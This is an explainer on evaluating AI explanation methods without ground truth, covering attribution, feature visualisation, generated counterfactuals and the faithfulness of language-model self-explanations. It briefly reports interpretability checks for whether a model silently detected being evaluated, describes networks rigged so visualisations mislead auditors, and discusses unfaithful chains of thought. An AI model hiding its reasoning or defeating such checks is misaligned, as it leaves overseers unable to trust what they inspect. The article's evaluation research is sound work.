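# Evaluating explanation methods without ground truth: generative, prototype, counterfactual and adversarial explanations

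## What explanations are for, and what ground truth would mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that builds tools for showing people why a model gives the outputs it does. These tools are needed because nobody writes the model's rules by hand. To make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, developers collect examples labeled with the right category and let an algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. No one decides which details of an input should count. An explanation method takes the finished model, and usually one input, and returns something meant to show a person why the model behaves as it does.

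Suppose a clinic has a classifier that estimates the probability of flu from a patient's record. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this case in *Why Should I Trust You?* to introduce LIME, an explanation method still in wide use. In their example, the model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu and decide how far to trust the prediction.

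LIME's list is a feature attribution: a score for each part of the input, each feature, that measures how much it contributed to the output. The basic idea is subtraction. Run the model on the whole input, take one part away, run it again and see how far the output has moved. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, give a formula that amounts to

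score of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and S is a symptom, a word, a patch of an image or whatever else one wants to score. If the flu model gives 0.80 for the full record and 0.55 once somebody deletes the sneezing, then sneezing scores 0.25. LIME works with many deletions at once. It removes random combinations of parts, records the model's output for each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, with the variants closest to the original counting most. In both procedures "without" hides a decision, because most models cannot accept a hole in the input and somebody has to choose what goes there instead.

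*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found that attribution was the most common type of explanation in the papers it reviewed, but attribution answers only one kind of question. A generative explanation shows what the model responds to, for instance with an artificial patient record synthesised to push the flu output as high as possible. A prototype explanation shows which typical case the input resembles, such as an earlier patient with a textbook flu. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, removing the headache from the record might be enough to turn "flu" into "no flu". An adversarial example shows where the model goes wrong, for instance when a small, deliberate edit to the record makes it miss an obvious case.

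Not every model needs an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of postal code sorting, where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has already earned trust. They argue that the need for explanations comes from gaps in how people state a problem. For example, designers may optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation is one way to make such a gap visible.

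People want different things from explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Understanding patterns in the data and enhancing trust were each a goal for 58.8% of them, and debugging the model was a goal for 52.9% (they could pick several). The sample is small, but these goals call for different right answers. Someone debugging wants to know about the model, while someone looking for patterns in the data wants to use the model to learn about the world the data came from.

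### Three things called ground truth

Ground truth here means the correct explanation, against which a proposed explanation could be checked. Ribeiro and colleagues built a deliberately bad classifier that helps show how many different explanations might count as correct. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

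Given a photo of a husky in the snow, the classifier outputs "wolf". If ground truth means *the rule that generated the data*, the correct explanation is the animal, since its species determines the label. If it means *the features the model actually uses*, the correct explanation is the snow. If it means *the reasons a human annotator would give*, the correct explanation is presumably the muzzle, the ears or the coat. A heatmap (the input image with its high-scoring regions coloured in) that highlights the snow is therefore accurate about the model, even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. A heatmap that highlights the face is wrong about which features the model uses.

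The generating rule and the annotator's reasons look alike here, but they can differ. A biopsy may determine whether a scan is labelled "cancer", while a radiologist marks the shadow she finds suspicious, and she may have marked the wrong one. The generating rule also depends on which steps in the dataset's creation one counts. Selecting the photographs was one of those steps, and it made snow a perfect predictor of the label within those 20 training photographs.

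Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the features the model actually uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate this notion from the data-generating process and state that faithfulness still applies when the model relies on spurious correlations, which are cues like the snow that occur with the label but have nothing to do with it.

Models can depart from human reasons even when nobody designs them to, as was done with the snow classifier. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset of passages with multiple-choice questions. It reached 65.7% accuracy. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the items (68.4% of those it had answered correctly). For most of the unchanged answers, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. An annotator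 who underlined the key words of the question as the reason for the answer would therefore often have misdescribed the model's reasons, although the result doesn't show what the model does use.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore rule out human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, because such labels reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ju and colleagues allow slightly more. Many attribution methods don't use human annotations, so when their scores match an annotator's, the match probably reflects something about the model, but a mismatch is not evidence against the method. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, comparing explanations with expert knowledge was still the most common check, at 44.1%, and 23.5% of respondents either did not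 evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

An explanation may be faithful to the model and still not give the user what they need. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model may detect the condition from the behaviour, and a counterfactual explanation may correctly report that different behaviour would change the output. But changing the behaviour would not treat the condition. Someone who needs the generating rule, to choose a treatment or make a discovery, can't get it from a faithful explanation of the model.

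### Faithfulness, plausibility and realism

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and a plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a textual explanation of each decision. Its output will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) stresses that even a sound argument for the right answer can be unfaithful if the model reached that answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who uses a model that predicts reoffending to help decide whether someone goes free. If she mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the real basis of the model's prediction, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

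Judging explanations by whether they look sensible cannot solve this problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lists the possibilities for a heatmap. If it looks odd, the model may be flawed and the heatmap faithful, or the model may be fine and the heatmap wrong. If it looks sensible, either both are in order or both have failed. The case where both have failed is the dangerous one, and it would occur if a method highlighted the husky's face in the snow classifier.

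Realism is how likely an input is under the distribution of real data, and it matters when an explanation method makes up inputs. A record of a six-year-old who has smoked for forty years is unrealistic, but the model still produces an output for it, and an explanation that uses it can be faithful. Papers on counterfactuals often call realism "plausibility". For example, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) uses the term for counterfactuals that lie in a dense region of the data. It helps to keep the two terms separate, because a made-up input can be realistic and still not convince anyone as an explanation.

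### Levels of evaluation and properties of a good explanation

Most of the literature classifies evaluations using Doshi-Velez and Kim's three-level scheme. *Application-grounded* evaluation, the most demanding level, tests explanations on experts doing their real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanations, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay participants can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation (the idea behind simulatability), or working out what would have to change for the output to change. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and computes a formal proxy, such as the length of the explanation. It is by far the cheapest. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people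 have validated the kind of model or proxy being used, but they also accept it for methods that are not yet mature and when experiments on people would be unethical.

The levels are not a ranking by faithfulness. Success on a real task is strong evidence that explanations are useful there, but useful explanations can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects how the model decided. They admit the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

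Nauta and colleagues' review breaks explanation quality into twelve properties to measure, known as Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". *Correctness* is their name for faithfulness and *coherence* for plausibility, and they insist on scoring the two separately. *Completeness* is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. An explanation that names only one of twenty symptoms that mattered can be correct but very incomplete. *Compactness* is how small the explanation is, and increasing it tends to reduce completeness.

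Among the other properties, *consistency* means that identical inputs get identical explanations, and *continuity* means that similar inputs get similar ones. *Contrastivity* is the ability to answer "why not?" and "what if?", which is the purpose of a counterfactual explanation. *Covariate complexity* concerns whether the units of the explanation mean anything to a person, as a beak does and a single pixel doesn't. *Context* is how well the explanation fits a particular user's needs. The remaining three are *composition* (how the explanation is presented), *confidence* (whether it includes statements of certainty) and *controllability* (whether the user can interact with it).

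### Why reading the weights does not supply the answer

A model's owner can print every weight in it, but the correct explanation can still be unknown, because the printout gives the complete computation without explaining it to anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this applies even to linear models, the simplest kind, which just multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. With hundreds or thousands of features, nobody can be expected to grasp why the model made a prediction, even if they can see every weight. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need an explanation.

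Any usable explanation has to leave things out. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as an approximation that will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs than keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful.

The difficulty remains even in a model small enough to hold in the head. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two weights. The model has to predict Y from two inputs, X2, which is unrelated to Y, and X1, which equals Y − X2. The best linear model adds the inputs, each with a weight of 1, and recovers Y exactly. Whether this model uses X2 depends on how X2 changes. If Y = 1 and X2 = 3, then X1 = −2 and the output is 1. Overwriting X2 with 5 while leaving X1 alone raises the output to 3, which suggests that X2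 matters. But if X2 had been 5 in the world to begin with, X1 would have been −4 and the output would still be 1, which suggests that X2 doesn't matter.

Haufe and colleagues call a variable like X2 a suppressor and give an ordinary medical example, a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may need a patient's age to correct the reading. An auditor who sees a large weight on age could easily conclude that the model discriminates against old people, when the weight cancels the effect of age on blood pressure.

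Many popular methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, give credit to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues consider this a failure because X2 carries no information about Y, so crediting it would mislead anyone looking for causes or bias. Judged by the subtraction formula, however, the credit is correct, because changing X2 changes the output. Both sides agree on the model's weights but disagree about what it means for the model to "use" a feature, and that depends on what the person asking wants to do.

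The correct explanation also depends on scope. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a great deal across the whole range of inputs but hardly at all for inputs similar to one patient's, or the reverse. A summary of the whole model and a summary of one prediction may therefore name different features and both be right.

The lack of ground truth is most harmful where people have the strongest reason to want explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites the system cards (the reports a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools in them to study questions such as whether a model had detected, but not said, that it was being evaluated. Nobody can independently check the results, and Anthropic mostly hedged about how far to trust them. The paper proposes testing explanation tools on questions of the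 same form whose answers are available, while accepting that a good score on them has no practical value in itself.

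## Generative explanations: synthesised images

LIME and other attribution methods explain one output at a time. Feature visualisations are pictures that show what a part of an image model responds to in general. A program builds each picture from scratch so that a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, a process called activation maximisation. A unit is one small component of a neural network, such as a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image), and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The unit may also be one of the model's final outputs, such as the one for "candle".

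Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) argue in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that synthesised images can help identify which features a unit responds to. Running many photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most is simpler, but if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates it, we can't tell whether the mower or the grass is responsible. If an image synthesised to activate the lawn mower output contains grass, we can be more confident that the network has learned to use the grass.

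### Activation maximisation step by step

The search starts from random noise. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight should change. Here the weights stay fixed and the same procedure works out how the colour of each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation. The program moves every pixel a little in that direction, runs the network again and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the input, and its goal is

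x* = the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, called the regulariser, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, the search usually produces an unrecognisable image, because there are so many possible images and many that activate a unit don't look like anything. The earliest remedies were designed by hand, such as blurring the image between steps, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or shifting the image at random. A widely used method by Olah and colleagues (2017) searches over the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents a newer variant called MACO. It keeps the strength of each frequency constant and searches only over the phases, which determine where the patterns sit.

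Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made penalties with a generator, a second network trained to turn a code (a list of numbers) into an image that looks as real as possible. The search now runs over codes:

y* = the code y that maximises a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image that the generator makes from y, ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and λ was 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the explained network to the image, then through the generator to the code, and neither network changes. The search can only find images that the generator can produce, so the results look far more realistic than earlier ones.

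Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, now serve as the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and searches for a text prompt whose image maximises the chosen units of a classifier. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to diffusion models themselves. It picks a feature inside the model and a time-step of the denoising process, then runs gradient ascent on a compressed version of the image. The search starts from an image that the model generated with the feature amplified, so some of the final image's content may come from that starting image.

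Other recent methods do not use a generator. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one procedure to the inner layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main kinds of image model, and also uses it to make adversarial examples. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the objective to finding an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class output, the references are random photographs of the class. For an inner unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit. Otherwise, the grass behind a bird could appear in the image for a beak unit.

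### Detail that the explained model may ignore

Suppose a unit responds to beaks, and two images activate it equally: a beak on a grey blur, and a complete robin on a branch. The activation term doesn't favour either image, but a generator trained on photographs will produce the robin because it has learned to produce whole birds. The feathers and the branch come from the generator, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the unit detects them. The opposite error can also occur, because the image will omit a texture that the generator can't produce, even if the unit responds most to that texture.

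A better-looking picture is therefore no evidence of a more faithful one. Görgün and colleagues say a key drawback of generators is that it is unclear which parts of a visualisation come from the explained network and which from the generator. They give the same warning about using diffusion models to make their own pictures more realistic. This problem also weakens the lawn mower argument. A generator that has seen mowers mostly on lawns may add the grass itself, in which case grass in the picture is weak evidence about the network.

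Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator makes every picture look natural. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. In one network the altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled, in another they had swapped colour channels, and in the third they were blurred. The researchers kept the same generator, which had been trained on normal photographs. The pictures for the altered classes still showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, so the generator does not make everything look natural. This is good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but it doesn't settle whether a particular branch or patch of grass came from the generator.

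Their procedure also shows how easily researchers can end up choosing images for their appearance. They tried many settings at random and kept those that gave the best images, and they report no correlation between how strongly an image activated the unit and how recognisable it was.

### Fréchet Inception Distance and other automatic scores

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a standard score for generated images. To compute it, one passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through a pretrained classifier, originally one called Inception, and records the activations of a late layer. Each set then has an average activation vector, m, and a covariance matrix, C, which describes how the activations vary and vary together. The score is

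FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. In words, FID is the squared distance between the two averages plus a measure of how differently the two sets vary. Lower is better, and two sets with the same average and the same covariance score zero.

The FID formula does not include the unit under study. If someone submitted real photographs of candles as the "visualisations" of a candle output, the FID would be close to perfect whatever the network relied on. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a faithful picture of the "wolf" output might be a white field, which would get a worse FID than a detailed picture of a wolf. FID measures realism, and a generator improves realism by design. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, states that methods with a learned generator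 "will inevitably yield lower FID scores", and it compares MACO only with methods that lack one.

The same paper adds a transferability score, which measures whether other classifiers respond to the picture in the same way. Görgün and colleagues similarly check whether CLIP, a model that matches images to text, can name the class. They also check whether the explained network assigns the picture to the right class. Some of their results for two convolutional networks follow. DeepInversion is an older method that also matches statistics of real images.

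| Network | Method | Explained network picks the right class | FID (lower is better) | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 9.20% | 1.80 | 9.33% |
| DenseNet121 | DeepInversion | 100.00% | 0.20 | 10.00% |
| DenseNet121 | VITAL | 99.93% | 0.27 | 58.70% |

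DeepInversion ranks first by FID on both networks, while VITAL is far ahead by CLIP. Neither ranking measures faithfulness. CLIP and the transferability score are higher for pictures that other models recognise, so a picture that correctly showed a quirk of the explained network would score lower. Checking whether the explained network assigns a picture to its intended class comes closest to testing faithfulness. MACO's pictures often fail this check, presumably because they raise other outputs even more. But passing shows only that the picture as a whole works, not which parts of it matter. Görgün and colleagues write that feature visualisation still lacks exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics.

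### A probabilistic framework for generated examples

FID also can't judge a single image, because it compares sets of images. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Generative Example-Based Explanations* about a related kind of explanation, in which a generator alters a given input. For instance, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit a photograph along directions found inside a large pretrained model. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues criticise papers in this area as "largely inconsistent in used definitions, experimental baselines, approaches to evaluation". They struggled to reproduce the results of two earlier diffusion methods, and the original papers lacked the necessary evaluations, so they couldn't compare their own algorithm with those methods.

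Their remedy is to define each kind of example by three conditions. Let x be the original input and x′ the generated one.

- *Closeness*: the distance between x and x′ is at most some threshold δ.
- *Validity*: the classifier gives the target class a higher probability for x′ than any other class.
- *Fidelity*: the probability of x′ under the real data distribution is at least some threshold ε.

A counterfactual explanation meets all three criteria. An adversarial example meets only the first two, because its probability under the real data is low. The framework adds the affirmative example, which starts from a counterfactual and changes it just enough to bring back the original class. "Fidelity" here means realism, so high fidelity in this sense does not show that an explanation is faithful.

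The real data distribution is unknown, so a generator has to approximate it. Vaeth and colleagues estimate how many more bits per dimension their diffusion model would need to encode the generated image than the original. A realistic image should need about as many bits as the original, and an adversarial one should need more. This worked on photographs of celebrities, where the counterfactuals, which added glasses to faces, needed 0.4 bits fewer than the originals and the adversarial examples needed 1.1 bits more. On synthetic pictures of sports balls, the counterfactuals needed 0.3 extra bits and the adversarial examples 0.4, a gap smaller than the spread among the counterfactuals. Yet the difference is easy to see in the images, since the counterfactuals removed the football and the adversarial examples showed no visible change.

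The definitions would make papers easier to compare, which is their main purpose, but they are weaker as a test of quality. The same diffusion model produces and scores the counterfactuals, so it may score them too favourably. The only information the metrics use about the classifier is its output for the finished image, and Vaeth and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics do not measure whether an example helps a particular user understand the classifier.

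### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The references were synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues in one condition and photographs in another.

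With synthetic references, the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time (±4 points, two standard errors). Guessing would give 50%, and people with no references did little better. The synthetic images therefore helped, but photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, helped more. With photographs, accuracy was 92% (±2), and correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single reference image, the figures were 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

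Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right for most purposes. A more important limit for faithfulness is that the test measures prediction on the images people see. If nearly every photograph that strongly activates a channel contains both a mower and grass, a participant can choose correctly without knowing which of them the channel detects. Finding out would take images that show one without the other, or a unit whose trigger an experimenter had planted.

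The experiment also used the easiest possible questions, with photographs from opposite extremes of a channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated it on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, and then made it harder. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online participants about 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

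Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine models, and they tended to help less the more accurate the model was. Part of that decline may be due to tuning, since researchers had tuned feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues could readjust only its most important settings for the other models. But tuning can't explain why scores with photographs didn't improve with larger models or more training data.

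For two of the models, the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. This small change brought accuracy close to chance with synthetic references and sharply reduced it with natural ones. Borowski's 82% is therefore close to a best case. People who can pick out the photograph that activates a unit most strongly may still know little about how the unit responds to other photographs.

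Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running such tests on the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Görgün and colleagues ran a smaller study of VITAL, in which 58 people rated how well a picture fitted a class name, rated how well a picture of an inner unit fitted the photographs that activate it, and described pictures in their own words. VITAL beat the other synthetic methods on all three tasks. However, two of the tasks treat the class name as the right answer, so a picture scores well if people recognise the class in it, even if the network relied on something else.

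### Visualisations unrelated to normal processing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that synthesised images can completely misrepresent how a network handles photographs. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a product of activation maximisation. The two are easy to tell apart because activation maximisation starts from noise and its images never look quite natural, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. A new unit uses the classifier's output to copy the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for synthetic images. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although on photographs it responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts.

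They repeated this circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, which let them shuffle all the visualisations or replace them with an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that are inactive on natural images and switch on only at the extreme activations that visualisations reach. They used it to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

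Such tampering requires access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the scenario may rarely be plausible. It would matter, though, to a regulator auditing a model that someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified network, Inception V1. If a synthetic cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They correlated activations layer by layer and rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored near 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

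The picture of the synthetic cat is still accurate in the narrow sense that it shows an input that activates the cat output very strongly. However, it does not show how the network arrives at "cat" for a photograph, which is usually what people want to know.

Better optimisation can't fix this, because even a perfect visualisation shows only the image at which a unit's activation is highest and, if one also searches downwards, the image at which it is lowest. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 1. Two units could share both extreme images, yet one might give 0.9 for almost every other image and the other 0.1. Someone who sees only the extreme images can't tell the units apart. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting these images guarantees better predictions than always guessing the midpoint. Nor does any guarantee correctly predicting whether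 a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. These guarantees require strong prior knowledge, such as that the function from image to activation is constant or is a straight line in one variable.

This is a worst-case statement. It is compatible with Borowski's participants doing much better than chance, because trained networks are not arbitrary functions. But it means that confidence in a visualisation has to come from tests on the network being visualised, not from the method.

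Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their layer-by-layer comparison on every new visualisation method. They describe passing it as necessary for a method to be trustworthy, but not sufficient. VITAL already optimises images to match the internal activations of real ones, so it would probably do well, but a pass would be weaker evidence that it is trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues also advise combining visualisations with photographs from the dataset, though they note that a model can be manipulated so that the photographs mislead too.

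Finally, they recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Nguyen and colleagues had already worked this way on a network that recognises human activities in video. The synthetic videos for its outputs had no smooth transitions between frames, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification did not change substantially.

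## Written explanations generated by language models

Generative explanations can also be text. If a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?", a user can ask why, and the model might write that all birds can fly. These self-explanations are easy to get and read, but it is hard to tell whether they are faithful.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the model's answer to a question and its explanation of that answer. In a *post-hoc* explanation, the model continues a text that already contains the question and the answer. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the computation that led to the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness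 or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that the answer and the explanation may depend on different parts of the input.

In a *chain of thought*, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. It computes the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer but doesn't have to. Parcalabescu and Frank describe tests by Lanham and colleagues (2023) that insert a mistake into the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and an experimenter changes the 6 to an 8. If the final answer is still 6, the model did not rely on the written calculation. However, chains of thought barely improved accuracy in those experiments, so the models may have been able to answer from the question alone.

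### Overlap with human-written reasons

Early work compared a model's reasons with reasons written by people. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label, then used those words to write the explanation.

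Researchers usually scored a model's explanation with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, in this case an explanation written by a crowd worker. Suppose a model must judge whether "A dog runs along a beach" and "A dog is asleep" contradict each other, and the crowd worker writes that a dog can't run and be asleep at the same time. The model might output "contradiction" merely because the word "asleep" often appeared in contradictions during training. It would still get a good score for writing that a dog can't sleep while it runs, and a bad score for the faithful explanation that "asleep" usually signals a contradiction.

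BLEU is most misleading when the model is wrong. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that if the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation supporting A will get a higher BLEU score than one supporting B. BLEU therefore rewards plausibility, but it doesn't measure even that reliably, because people word the same reason in many ways. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. This solves the wording problem, but it still judges explanations by what a person would say about the correct label.

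### Label leakage

A simulatability test checks whether explanations help a person or another model predict the explained model's output, and it does not require human-written reasons.

The obvious way for an explanation to do well on this test is to give the answer away, which is called *label leakage*. One of Hase and colleagues' examples is a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model picks "exhaustion" and explains that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted". The observer can match the explanation to the option without learning anything else about the model. Most good explanations mention their conclusion, so leakage isn't a defect in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label.

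Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses three predictions for each example: one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking ones)

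Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer's accuracy rises from 90% with the input alone to 100% with the explanation, a gain of 10 points. For the other 20, accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, a loss of 15 points. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 92%, but LAS is ½ (10 − 15) = −2.5 because the explanations that don't give the answer away mislead the observer.

Something similar happened in the experiments, which used the language model T5 as the observer. On a set of commonsense questions, one system's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of the system's outputs, slightly more than the 90.1% for human explanations of human answers. Yet the system's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for humans. BLEU scores did not reflect such differences. On SNLI, two systems had BLEU scores of 19.5 and 19.4 but LAS values of −15.8 and 4.3.

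LAS weights leaking and non-leaking explanations equally, so when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Leakage is less of a problem if the observer has to predict what the model will do on *other* inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. Its "counterfactuals" are related inputs, and the model's output on them need not differ from its original output. The procedure has four steps.

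1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation should help to answer.
3. An observer infers from the explanation what the model should answer to each one, and discards any question that the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The experimenters put the remaining questions to the model and count how often its answers match the observer's.

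*Precision* is the share of matches. *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of remaining questions, so an explanation scores higher if the questions it settles are more varied.

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and is then asked whether sparrows, owls, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. From the explanation, an observer would expect "yes" for the first four but couldn't predict the answer for bats, which aren't birds. If the model says "yes" for sparrows and owls but "no" for penguins and ostriches, its answers match two of the four predictions, so precision is 50%. The explanation fails because it misdescribes the model, not because it is false about birds. If the model had said that penguins and ostriches can fly, precision would have been 100%.

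One can compute generality as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions, where similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across them, ignoring common words like "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word of three, as does every other pair among the four questions, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Replacing the owl question with "Could an owl cross a river without a bridge?" would leave three of the six pairs with no shared words and raise generality to about 0.83.

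Chen and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc explanations overall. In one failure, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no".

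To check the measure, the researchers also had the model justify the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. So a model can justify either answer, but its justification for the answer it actually chose is a much better guide to its behaviour.

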